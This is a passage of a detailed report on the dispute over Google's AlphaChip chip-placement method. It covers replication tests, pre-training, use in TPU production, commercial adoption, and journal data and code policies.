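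### The proxy cost and the starting positions

Goldie and colleagues had criticised the 2023 correlation study for using one 45-nanometre design and only layouts with a proxy cost below 0.9. The 2025 team repeated the study with 30 of the agent's layouts of the 7-nanometre Ariane, all with a proxy cost below 1.0. The Kendall correlation of the proxy cost was 0.40 with routed wirelength, 0.32 with power, 0.09 with TNS and 0.05 with WNS.

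With 30 layouts, unrelated rankings would typically give a value within about 0.13 of zero. The link with wirelength is therefore real, and stronger than the 0.26 found in 2023. The timing values are what one would expect if there were no link.

The new study only partly answers the criticism, because it still covers one design and a narrow range of good layouts.

The retest of the starting positions favours the Google authors. In the 2023 study, wires got longer when the team replaced the commercial tool's component positions with useless ones. This time the team trained the agent from scratch on the 7-nanometre Ariane with the real positions, with no positions, and with all components at the same point, trying three different points.

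| Starting positions | Routed wirelength (m) | TNS (ns) |
|---|---|---|
| From the commercial tool | 1.026 | −184 |
| All at the centre | 0.985 | −79 |
| All at the lower left | 0.952 | −113 |
| All at the upper right | 0.993 | −83 |
| None | 0.975 | −82 |

The layouts made with the commercial tool's positions were the worst of the five on both measures. That was probably bad luck, since nine repeated runs with the same positions averaged 1.008 metres and −160 nanoseconds. But there is no sign that the agent benefited from the tool's positions. Cheng and colleagues describe the results as very similar and acknowledge that this differs from their earlier finding of a difference of up to 10 percent, which came from older code, shorter training and a 45-nanometre design.

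On this evidence, Goldie and colleagues were right that the positions are unimportant, at least for Ariane. The critics' suggestion that the agent owed part of its quality to a commercial placer now has little support.

### Pre-training

Pre-training, which the 2023 study left out, made little consistent difference on Ariane but shortened the wires on BlackParrot and MemPool Group. On BlackParrot, the pre-trained agent's wires were shorter than those of the agent trained from scratch by 31 percent at 45 nanometres, 22 percent at 7 and 16 percent at 12. On MemPool Group, they were shorter by 6 percent at 45 nanometres and 10 percent at 12. TNS improved in four of these five cases. Each figure comes from a single pair of runs, but the wires were shorter in all five cases.

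The objection therefore had merit, and Google's note about Ariane was a poor reason to expect that pre-training wouldn't matter elsewhere. But pre-training did not reverse the result, because the pre-trained agent's placements still had longer wires than those of CMP and the human experts in all five cases.

The team also tried doing its own pre-training. The checkpoint remains open to doubt because Google trained it on 20 TPU blocks, which may not resemble open processors. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*, Google recommends pre-training on one's own blocks for the best results.

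For each technology, the team made seven variants of Ariane by mirroring the positions of its external connections or shifting them by 3 percent of a side. It trained a network on the variants for 200 iterations, then fine-tuned it on the original. This network did worse than Google's checkpoint in all three technologies, although close copies of the target should be ideal training data. In the 12-nanometre technology it also did worse than a network trained from scratch, with a proxy cost of 0.736 compared with 0.704.

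Pre-training did not make learning faster either. In the 2022 Google experiments by Summer Yue and colleagues, an agent starting from scratch took five times longer to reach a good layout than a pre-trained one. But in the 2025 assessment, all three versions took about the same time on Ariane.

Training from scratch had failed on the design with four copies of Ariane, but the agent converged after the team pre-trained it on variants of the one-copy and two-copy designs. Google's checkpoint did better still, with an HPWL of 3.89 metres against 5.53 for the team's network. The Google authors' case for pre-training looks strongest on designs like this one, which are too large for the agent to learn from scratch.

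The team could not reproduce anything like Google's pre-training, though. It tried to train networks on sets of three to seven variants of MemPool Group at 45 nanometres. Training converged with three and four variants, but not with five or seven. At 12 nanometres, training failed on all five sets. Pre-training on the four-copy Ariane alone also failed.

Google's team, which pre-trained on 20 different blocks, may have used more computing, different settings or blocks that are easier to learn from. Cheng and colleagues leave open how much more computing or how many more iterations a varied training set would need. Until someone outside Google succeeds in pre-training on such a set, a company cannot be confident of building its own version of the checkpoint from the published method.

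### Gaps that remain

In an appendix, Cheng and colleagues list each objection with their response and enter "None" under remaining gaps every time, which is too generous to their own study. They did not match the 16 GPUs and 512 collection jobs of the *Nature* experiments, although Google's own documents suggest that doing so would mostly save time. They used the same proxy-cost weights for every technology, so they did not test the suggestion that older technologies need different weights. The academic 7-nanometre technology also differs from a factory's own process, and nobody outside Google has tested the agent on a TPU block.

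Cheng and colleagues also left out DREAMPlace, a newer analytical program that Goldie and colleagues now recommend for positioning the standard-cell clusters. They kept the force-directed method from the *Nature* paper because they wanted to judge the published claims, and because DREAMPlace is itself a strong placer that could obscure how much the agent contributed. At a reviewer's suggestion they tested AlphaChip with DREAMPlace on three designs, but the reviewers later advised against including this test in the article, so the team posted the results separately. The choice is reasonable for judging the 2021 paper, but a company deciding whether to use AlphaChip today would want the newer combination in the main comparison.

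### Replies and later work

Goldie and colleagues published their objections four months before Cheng and colleagues submitted the updated study, so the objections do not address its tests of the checkpoint. Cheng and colleagues wrote that, as of November 2025, they knew of no published work in which anyone else had reproduced the *Nature* claims.

Some later researchers treat the agent's slow learning as a known weakness. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) credits AlphaChip as the first method to treat macro placement as a reinforcement learning problem, but notes that it needs a great many attempts to learn. The paper favours learning a reward from expert layouts instead, on the grounds that quality depends on many things besides wirelength.

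The scoring formula has also been used outside the dispute. A 2026 macro placement contest sponsored by the trading firm Hudson River Trading and the company Partcl scored entries by wirelength plus half the density and half the congestion, the same weights UC San Diego used. In *How team Archgen Ranked First*, the winning team's account, naveenvenkat refers readers to the UC San Diego project's documentation for the exact definitions and warns that a layout can look clean but still fail hours later, when the router runs out of room.

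## What use in Google's chips and adoption by others show

Outside tests have used open processor designs, but Google developed its method for TPU blocks. The developers' main answer to critics is that Google's engineers chose the agent's layouts for real chips, which now run in its data centres. The strength of this evidence depends on what alternatives the engineers had and how many of the agent's layouts they rejected.

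### Production figures

Goldie and colleagues write that Google sent TPU v5e to the factory with 10 of the agent's layouts in August 2020, v5p with 15 in September 2021, and Trillium, the sixth generation, with 25 in October 2022. Google adopted another seven in March 2024 for Axion, a general-purpose data-centre processor. They say that other Alphabet hardware, which they cannot yet disclose, also uses the method. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, Goldie said that Google had since used the method in a fourth TPU generation.

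The Stack exaggerated when it described three generations of TPU as "created by" the system. The agent placed the macros in some of the blocks, and other software did most of the remaining layout work. According to Goldie, a TPU has dozens of blocks, so the agent probably wasn't used for most of v5e's. She and her colleagues write that the method's share of blocks has grown with every generation. The number of blocks it was used on has grown, but they don't give each chip's total, so readers cannot work out the share.

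Google DeepMind has also reported average reductions in wire length compared with layouts by the TPU physical design team. The reductions were 3.2 percent for v5e and 6.2 percent for Trillium, according to The Decoder. The table compares these figures with averages calculated from the results in the *Nature* paper.

| Layouts | Blocks | Average wire length compared with human layouts |
|---|---|---|
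| Google's method, *Nature* paper | 5 | 2.3% shorter |
| RePlAce, *Nature* paper | 5 | 6.5% shorter |
| Google's method, TPU v5e | 10 | 3.2% shorter |
| Google's method, Trillium | 25 | 6.2% shorter |

RePlAce saved slightly more wire on the *Nature* blocks than the agent did in Trillium, yet the *Nature* authors considered three of RePlAce's five layouts unusable because of poor timing or congestion. The blocks are different, so this is not a fair comparison of the two programs, but it does mean that a 6 percent saving in wire length is not enough to make a layout better than a human one.

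The TPU engineers seem to have found HPWL, an estimate of wire length, inadequate too. Goldie recalled that when she and Mirhoseini first showed them results in HPWL, the engineers were "kind of angry" and asked for routed wirelength, congestion, timing violations, power and area instead. Google's 2024 announcement has a chart of wire length for the production blocks but none of timing or power.

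The announcement also doesn't say whether the averages include blocks where the engineers kept their own layouts. If Google averaged only the layouts it adopted, even a method no better than the engineers would appear to save wire. Suppose the agent's wires are as likely to be longer as shorter, and the differences follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Counting only the blocks where the agent wins, the average saving is

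σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8σ

With a standard deviation of 4 percent, the apparent saving would be 3.2 percent, the same as the v5e figure. Matching the Trillium figure would take a standard deviation of nearly 8 percent, compared with about 2.7 percent on the five *Nature* blocks. Selection could therefore account for much of the saving in v5e, but probably not for all of it in Trillium.

### The argument from use

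Markov has suggested that Google may be "dogfooding" the method, meaning using its own product partly to promote it. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, because the TPU is a multi-billion-dollar project that matters far more to Google than a research paper. They add that the TPU team took a long time to trust their layouts, even after the agent was beating human experts on the measurements.

Goldie said on the Sequoia Capital podcast that each block belongs to an engineer or a small team, who take the blame if anything goes wrong. An engineer who picked the agent's layout took responsibility for an unfamiliar, often curved arrangement, and might also seem to admit that their own was worse. Goldie said she and Mirhoseini showed the TPU team new results every week for about two years.

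This account comes from the developers, but it is believable, and it makes Markov's suggestion unlikely. Engineers with that much at stake would hardly accept bad layouts for publicity. They also used more of the agent's layouts in each later TPU, which they probably would not have done if the first ones had caused serious trouble.

Goldie went further and said the agent had to be "better in every single metric" before an engineer would choose its layout. The *Nature* results don't fit that rule, because the human layout was better on at least two of the seven measures for each of the five blocks. Either the engineers were more flexible than she remembers, or the layouts they adopted were better than the published ones.

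Even under a strict rule, the engineers were comparing the agent's layout with their own. Goldie says they made theirs "in collaboration with commercial tools", so the comparison was not with hand placement alone. She does not say whether they also tried a fully automatic macro placer such as CMP, which produced shorter wires than the agent in all nine of UC San Diego's main cases. The engineers could reasonably have chosen the agent's layout over their own even if such a placer would have produced a better one.

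The only reported test of the agent against automatic commercial placers on TPU blocks is the blind study of May 2020, which covered 20 blocks. Google has released the score but not the measurements. Three months after the study, Google sent the agent's layouts for ten v5e blocks to the factory. If the 20 blocks in the study were from v5e, the engineers used the agent's layout for at most half of them. Google has published no comparison with commercial tools for the blocks in v5p, Trillium or Axion.

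Google may also have had good reasons to use the agent that had little to do with finding the best layout, such as its speed. The agent's use in production is good evidence that the method is useful at Google, but much weaker evidence that it beats the alternatives. Google has a commercial reason to claim that it does, because it rents out TPUs through its cloud business.

Patrick Madden of Binghamton University told Communications of the ACM that if AlphaChip works, Google could run the public benchmarks itself and everyone would be astonished. For more than 20 years, Madden has tracked the wire lengths that academic placers achieve. His chart averages results over 18 designs, and higher scores mean more wire. RePlAce scores 1, and two versions of National Taiwan University's NTUplace score 1.01 and 1.04. Simulated annealing scores 1.17, and Google's method scores 1.35.

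Madden took Google's score from UC San Diego's results for an agent without pre-training, so his chart is not a new test of the method. But Google could answer him by running its pre-trained agent on the same designs, without revealing anything about its TPUs.

### MediaTek

The best-known outside user is MediaTek, a Taiwanese company that designs processors for phones. Google DeepMind says MediaTek extended AlphaChip to speed up work on its most advanced chips while improving their power, performance and area. According to The Decoder, one of these chips is the Dimensity Flagship 5G, used in Samsung phones.

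Google's announcement includes a statement from MediaTek but no measurements. A company has little reason to tell its competitors exactly how much a design method helps. MediaTek says it extended the technique "in combination with the industry's best practices", so some of the improvement may have come from those practices.

MediaTek's published research is on a related but different problem, the placement of flexible blocks, which can change shape, unlike macros. Goldie and colleagues cite a 2022 conference paper by Jen-Wei Lee and others, *A Learning-Based Algorithm for Early Floorplan With Flexible Blocks*, as an example of a chipmaker extending their work. MediaTek evidently found the general idea worth developing, but that isn't evidence of how AlphaChip itself compares with CMP or annealing on fixed macros.

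### Later learning-based placers

Goldie and colleagues credit AlphaChip with "an explosion of work on AI for chip design". Their examples include two placers by Yao Lai and others. MaskPlace (2022) represents the partly filled block as a set of images, and ChiPFormer (2023) learns from a stored collection of layouts before it places a new circuit. They also cite a program by Yunqi Shi and others that uses black-box optimisation, a family of search methods that includes annealing and does not require a trained agent.

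Most of the placers that followed AlphaChip have aimed for a low macro-only HPWL, and they lagged behind older methods in the 2024 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which measured routed layouts. That result is evidence about these later programs rather than AlphaChip itself.

The academics quoted in Google DeepMind's announcement mostly praise the paper's influence. One calls it a "cornerstone" of research on reinforcement learning for chip design, and another says it has influenced their work on logic synthesis. The paper did influence the field, and researchers were still publishing new reinforcement learning placers in 2026. But a paper can start a productive line of research even if its comparisons with older methods were weak.

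### Ricursive Intelligence

Goldie and Mirhoseini now run Ricursive Intelligence, a company that depends partly on AlphaChip's reputation. They launched it on 2 December 2025 with $35 million from a funding round led by Sequoia Capital, at a valuation of $750 million, according to the company's *World-Renowned AI Chip Design Pioneers Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini Secure $35M* (2025). Less than two months later they raised another $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ricursive Intelligence nabs $300M to speed up chip design with AI* (2026). Lightspeed led the second round. The other investors included Sequoia and Nvidia's venture capital arm, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that represented the company.

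The founders want to use AI at every stage of chip design, not only macro placement. They hope better AI will lead to better chips, which can then be used to train better AI. Their long-term aim is to make the industry "designless". Many chip companies already leave manufacturing to specialists such as TSMC, and the founders think other companies could have custom chips without employing hundreds or thousands of designers.

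Mirhoseini expects the first customers to be existing chip designers, and has named Nvidia, AMD, Arm and MediaTek. Nvidia is also an investor in the company, and MediaTek is the main outside company that Google cites as a user of AlphaChip. Sequoia was already an investor when it interviewed the founders about their success with TPUs, and the founders had an obvious interest in describing that work favourably.

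The company plans to train its models on artificial chip designs, partly to keep each customer's data private. Goldie thinks this could supply far more examples than customers ever would. If it works, it would ease the shortage of training designs outside Google. It may be difficult, though, given the trouble the UC San Diego team had with its own pre-training.

Ricursive's later work has moved partly away from AlphaChip. In 2026 it released Ripple-65B Preview, a general-purpose language model that it says cost $32 million to develop. According to the company's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model*, a related model powers its chip design platform. The company reported a score of 80.5 on TerminalBench 2.1, a test of coding agents, but no results for chip placement. Ricursive could therefore succeed with language models even if the critics are right about the 2021 method,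 or fail for reasons unrelated to it.

### The view from Synopsys

In April 2026 Semiconductor Engineering published *AI's Potential And Limitations In Chip Design*, which contained excerpts from a panel discussion at a Synopsys conference. Thomas Andersen, Synopsys's vice president for AI and machine learning, said people had tried reinforcement learning in core chip-design algorithms but that it "hasn't really panned out".

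Andersen argued that different problems need different techniques, and that AI is not necessarily the best way to place millions of objects. He thought AI was better suited to work that engineers now do themselves, such as debugging and cleaning up the files that set a design's constraints. He did not name AlphaChip or give any test results.

Synopsys competes with Ricursive, so Andersen had a commercial reason to play down a method that might replace his company's tools. But he runs AI work at Synopsys, a large design-software company, and would probably know if reinforcement learning had produced a clearly better placer there. Synopsys also sells AI products, so he had no reason to dismiss AI in general. His remark is informed opinion, but it is weaker evidence than a published comparison would be.

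Andersen expected AI to automate much of the work of running chip-design tools within about two years, but not to replace them. Ricursive's founders are more ambitious, but they too now rely on language models. They could sell a system that runs existing placement programs without first showing that reinforcement learning places macros better.

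## Why outsiders could not settle the question: data, code, licences and journal rules

More than five years after the *Nature* paper, nobody has published a comparison of Google's method, a commercial placer and a well-built annealer on the same TPU blocks. Several groups had part of what they needed for that test, but no group had all of it and was also free to publish the results.

### Who could check what

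The table lists what each group had to work with. It draws partly on Markov's comparison of the groups in *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*.

| Group | Google's TPU blocks | Google's internal code | Pre-training data | Commercial tools | Public designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature* authors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but licences restricted publication | Yes, but the paper used only Ariane |
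| *Stronger Baselines* group | 20 blocks | Yes | Used its 20 test blocks | None in the manuscript | 17 IBM circuits |
| UC San Diego team | No | No, only the released code | No, only the 2024 checkpoint | Cadence's, with permission to publish scripts | IBM circuits and three open processors |
| Markov, for his 2024 article | Others' results | Others' results | No | Others' results | Others' results |
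| *Nature*'s reviewers, 2020 to 2021 | Results only | No sign of access | No sign of access | No sign of access | Asked for tests, but the paper has none |
| *Nature*'s reviewers, 2023 to 2024 | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

Apart from the *Nature* authors, only the *Stronger Baselines* group is known to have tested the method on Google's own blocks, and it needed Google's permission to publish. The UC San Diego team could publish freely but had to find or build its own test designs. While working on *Stronger Baselines*, Markov may have seen material that his readers could not, but he does not say what he had access to.

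Every group could get the public designs. Patrick Madden of Binghamton University told Communications of the ACM that "everybody has a secret sauce" and that this is why the field has open benchmarks. Anyone can calculate a layout's wire length from its coordinates without seeing the program that produced it.

Cheng and colleagues used a log in Google's code repository to estimate how fast Google's training ran. That log is no longer available, which makes their estimate harder to check.

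### Nature's policy on data and code

The *Nature* journals' policy, as quoted by Markov, requires authors to make "materials, data, code, and associated protocols promptly available to readers without undue ...". Readers whose requests are refused should write to the journal's chief editor. Taken literally, the policy would have obliged Google to release the five TPU blocks or something equivalent.

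In its current *Research data policy*, Springer Nature also accepts that authors cannot always share data publicly, for example because of research participants' privacy, and asks them to state any conditions for access. Its *Data policy FAQs* permit "reasonable restrictions" for reasons that include privacy and biosafety. The examples in these documents don't cover a chip company's trade secrets.

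In practice, the editors have a good deal of discretion. In Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024), Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, said the policy was meant to make data and code available "upon reasonable request". She said the editors weigh many factors when authors want to withhold something, and look for substitutes such as pseudocode, an outline of a program in ordinary language. She was answering questions about a different Google paper, and *Nature* does not seem to have explained which exception, if any, it applied to the chip paper.

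That paper had separate statements for data and code. The authors wrote that the data supporting their findings were "available within the paper and the Extended Data". The paper includes measurements of the finished layouts, which let a reader check the percentages, but not the circuits (netlists) needed to lay out a block. The publisher's FAQs now define the data that authors should share as the minimum that supports a study's central findings, and it is hard to see how the data for a placement result could meet that definition without the netlist.

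The code was available "upon reasonable request". Journals have long accepted this phrase, but it sets no deadline and lets the authors decide which requests are reasonable. Authors can also lose access to the code when they change jobs. Markov says that Goldie and Mirhoseini left Google in August 2022. If so, they could hardly have handed over the company's internal code themselves after that.

Markov reads the peer review file as showing that *Nature* accepted the paper on condition that the authors release their code and data. If so, the editors gave up most of their leverage by publishing on a promise when they could have asked for the files first. The publisher's current policy entitles reviewers to request the data and code they need to judge a manuscript. If Kahng had seen the clustering script during his review, he could have asked about the starting positions before publication.

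### Tool licences and company approval

Licences for commercial chip-design tools can limit what a customer may publish about a tool's performance. Google's developers gave this as their reason for leaving the commercial tools out of the *Nature* paper. The terms of Google's licences are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether they ruled out every comparison or only those that named the vendor. Goldie and colleagues published their wins and losses against two unnamed commercial tools in 2024, so some anonymous comparison was evidently possible by then.

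In such cases, Markov advises comparing a new method with academic programs instead, and not making much of small improvements. This is sensible, but it doesn't show whether the method beats commercial tools, which a chipmaker would care about most.

Licences can also stop researchers from sharing their run scripts, which contain the commands and settings a tool uses to place the cells, build the clock network and route the wires. Two teams with identical macro positions could get different timing if their scripts differed. Cadence allowed Cheng and colleagues to publish their scripts, so anyone with a licence for version 21.1 of Cadence's Genus (for synthesis) and Innovus (for placement and routing) can now repeat the team's measurements through routing.

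In their 2023 paper, the UC San Diego researchers credited this openness to "policy changes" at Cadence and Synopsys. Neither company would tell Communications of the ACM what had changed. A vendor that controls permission could in principle allow only the comparisons it likes. Cadence's own placer did very well in the published tests, and nobody outside the company knows whether it would have given the same permission if its placer had lost, though there is no sign that it made permission depend on the results.

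Anyone can run open-source tools such as OpenROAD and publish the results. But Google used commercial software to finish its blocks, so results from open-source tools would be less direct evidence about its chips.

Employees also need their company's approval to publish, with good reason, since a paper can reveal trade secrets or contain poor work. In this dispute, however, Google owned the method and the test blocks and also decided whether its employees could publish their criticism. Its refusal kept *Stronger Baselines* from journal reviewers, who might have rejected the manuscript or forced the *Nature* authors to answer it.

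In 2023 Communications of the ACM reported that some experts outside Google did not want to speak openly because the company has so much influence over academics' research resources. Madden did speak but said, "I do not want to be in a fight with Google."

Google also asked the court to seal Chatterjee's amended complaint conditionally, arguing that it contained confidential material. The document was still public in March 2023. Without it, outsiders would know very little about the internal tests that came before *Stronger Baselines*.

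### How journals investigate, and how long it takes

*Nature* declined to discuss the chip paper in 2023, citing confidentiality. A spokesperson told Communications of the ACM that the journal normally consults the authors and, where appropriate, reviewers and other experts, and then responds in a way that "provides clarity for our readers as to the outcome". *Nature* published the addendum 18 months after the first press report of the inquiry, but readers still did not learn the outcome.

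The lawsuit may have slowed *Nature*'s inquiry. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, suggested in 2023 that Google might want the case resolved before doing anything about the paper. The addendum came after the settlement, but the authors say *Nature* had finished its second peer review before the case was settled, and there is no direct evidence that the lawsuit affected the inquiry.

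ACM, which is investigating Markov's article, also keeps its inquiries confidential. ACM's *Disclosure Committee Report* (2023) explains that suspicion of an investigation alone has damaged people's careers, and that colleagues have sometimes shunned offenders far beyond the official penalty. These are good reasons for discretion, but they also show why the notice on Markov's article harms him even though ACM has reached no public conclusion.

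Confidentiality makes it harder to spot a poor investigation. ACM's *JIC Public Announcement Feb 8 2021* (2021) describes an inquiry into misconduct allegations connected with ISCA, a computer architecture conference. The committee closed it in December 2019 without further action. A month later, ACM learned of a witness the committee had not interviewed, and an anonymous blogger posted evidence that someone had breached the conference's confidential peer review. The first inquiry had missed evidence, some of which came to light only because an outsider published it. ACM opened a second investigation and announced its results in February 2021.

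ACM's Ethics and Plagiarism Committee handles most complaints about ACM publications and passes the most serious cases to the full Publications Board. The committee is a small group of volunteers, and a case can take a year or more, according to Retraction Watch's *Computer science society creates new research integrity role to address case backlog*. ACM has decided to hire a director of research integrity to speed up the handling of cases.

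The workload has grown quickly. ACM's *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* lists 15 new complaints in fiscal year 2017 and 82 in fiscal year 2025. The average time to resolve a case over the whole period was 7.7 months, but that figure leaves out every case still open. ACM dismissed six of the 82 complaints from 2025 and had resolved only five of the other 76, in an average of 8.3 months. If the remaining 71 each took two years, the true average for that year would be

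(5 × 8.3 + 71 × 24) / 76 ≈ 23 months

Some ACM investigations take more than two years. Solal Pirelli, a software engineer, reported plagiarised conference papers to ACM in October 2022. More than two years later, ACM had retracted at least 27 papers from a related set of conferences, but the papers he first reported carried only an expression of concern, according to Retraction Watch's *Computing society pulls works for ‘citation falsification’*. Scott Delman, ACM's director of publications, agreed that investigations "take far too long to conduct".

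By December 2026, two years had passed since Goldie and colleagues complained about Markov in the magazine's letters pages. ACM has not said when it received a formal complaint, so the inquiry may have started more recently. If the case is mainly about disclosure, it is unusual, because one of the 82 complaints in fiscal year 2025 concerned a conflict of interest, while 62 concerned authorship violations such as plagiarism.

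In one of its published case summaries, ACM penalised an author for suggesting their former doctoral supervisor as a reviewer. The two had last worked together more than five years earlier, but ACM treats that relationship as a lifelong conflict of interest. Kahng was Markov's doctoral supervisor, which the magazine article does not mention. The summary is about choosing reviewers, so ACM might not apply the same rule to an author who assesses a former supervisor's research.

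ACM rarely issues expressions of concern. In *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, Oppenlaender (2026) counted one from ACM in the Retraction Watch database as of February 2026, compared with 726 from Springer Nature. That is about 0.02 per 10,000 papers published by ACM and 0.9 per 10,000 published by Springer Nature. The database may be incomplete, but the gap is large. ACM calls its own threshold for retraction "extremely high", and almost all of its 354 recorded retractions stem from a single incident. Given that record, a retraction of Markov's article would be surprising.

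### Two results from AlphaFold

Google DeepMind presented its results in two other ways with AlphaFold, a series of programs that predict the shapes of proteins and similar molecules. The second version, AlphaFold 2, became well known through a contest called CASP in 2020. Every two years, the organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. Teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the measurements.

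In the CASP protein-structure contest, DeepMind could not pick easy proteins or train on the answers, and it did not have to release any code. Markov had this contest in mind when he told Communications of the ACM that it was "nonsensical to compare AlphaChip to AlphaFold". He is right that the evidence differs. But a protein prediction can be checked against a measured shape, while a chip block has many acceptable layouts, so judges of a placement contest would have to agree on a tool, a set of measurements and a time limit.

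DeepMind later released AlphaFold 2's code and model. Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues credit that release with much of the research that followed, including new methods for designing proteins (*AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*).

They wrote their letter because *Nature* had published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 without its code. Readers got pseudocode and a website that allowed ten predictions a day. It could not handle new drug-like molecules, although predicting how these behave was one of the paper's central claims. Roland Dunbrack, who reviewed the paper and signed the letter, repeatedly asked for the code during the review but never received it.

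DeepMind had argued that the website balanced researchers' access against DeepMind's commercial interests (Human Progress, *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*). Its sister company Isomorphic Labs was using AlphaFold3 to look for drugs. After more than 500 people signed the letter, the developers promised to release the model to academics within six months. The code came out on 11 November 2024 for non-commercial use (Goddard, 2024, *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*). Users had to apply for the trained model, and approval took two or three days.

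| Result | What outsiders could check | What they could not check |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, at CASP in 2020 | Accuracy on proteins with unpublished shapes | How the program worked, until the code came out |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Ten predictions a day for permitted molecules | New drug-like molecules, or anything on a large scale |
| AlphaFold 3, from November 2024 | The code, and the trained model for approved academics | Little, apart from limits on commercial users |
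| Google's chip paper, June 2021 | The arithmetic in the results | Any new layout |
| Google's chip method, from August 2024 | New layouts of public designs | The original results on TPU blocks |

Chip researchers waited seven months for incomplete code and 38 months for a trained agent, while AlphaFold 3's users waited six months for the code and the trained model. Far more scientists wanted to use AlphaFold, which probably explains much of the difference.

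### Trade secrets and stricter rules

A company has a strong case for keeping a chip design private. The netlist of a TPU block would show competitors how Google built part of a product worth billions of dollars. If journals insisted on seeing such designs, companies might publish less, and other researchers would lose the ideas as well as the data. *Nature*'s editors made a related argument after the AlphaFold 3 complaints. According to a summary in the student-run GGR Newsletter, they wrote that most research is privately funded and that journals should engage with it while making sure it is reproducible.

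Goldie and Mirhoseini have pointed out that companies rarely release the source code of commercial design tools. Cadence keeps CMP's code secret, and by that standard Google has been fairly open. But anyone with a licence can run CMP on any design and measure the result, which is how the UC San Diego team tested it. Outsiders could not do this with Google's method when the paper came out.

Supporters of stricter rules mostly accept that companies may keep secrets, but object to them getting a journal's endorsement while they do so. Wankowicz and colleagues write that the AlphaFold 3 paper disclosed enough for a company's website but too little for a scientific publication. ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* proposes that companies post such work as a preprint until they are ready to release what others need to reproduce it. Vardi said that as an editor he would not have published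 the chip paper, because it made a huge claim without enough evidence.

A rule requiring the release of all data and code would probably have kept the chip paper out of *Nature*, along with a method that many researchers have since built on. Before publication, the editors could instead have required results on public circuits and the code for the annealer, which was based on a method from the 1980s, without asking Google to reveal anything about a TPU. Trade secrecy justifies withholding the TPU blocks, but it is a poor reason for withholding the annealer code and does not explain the lack of results on public circuits.
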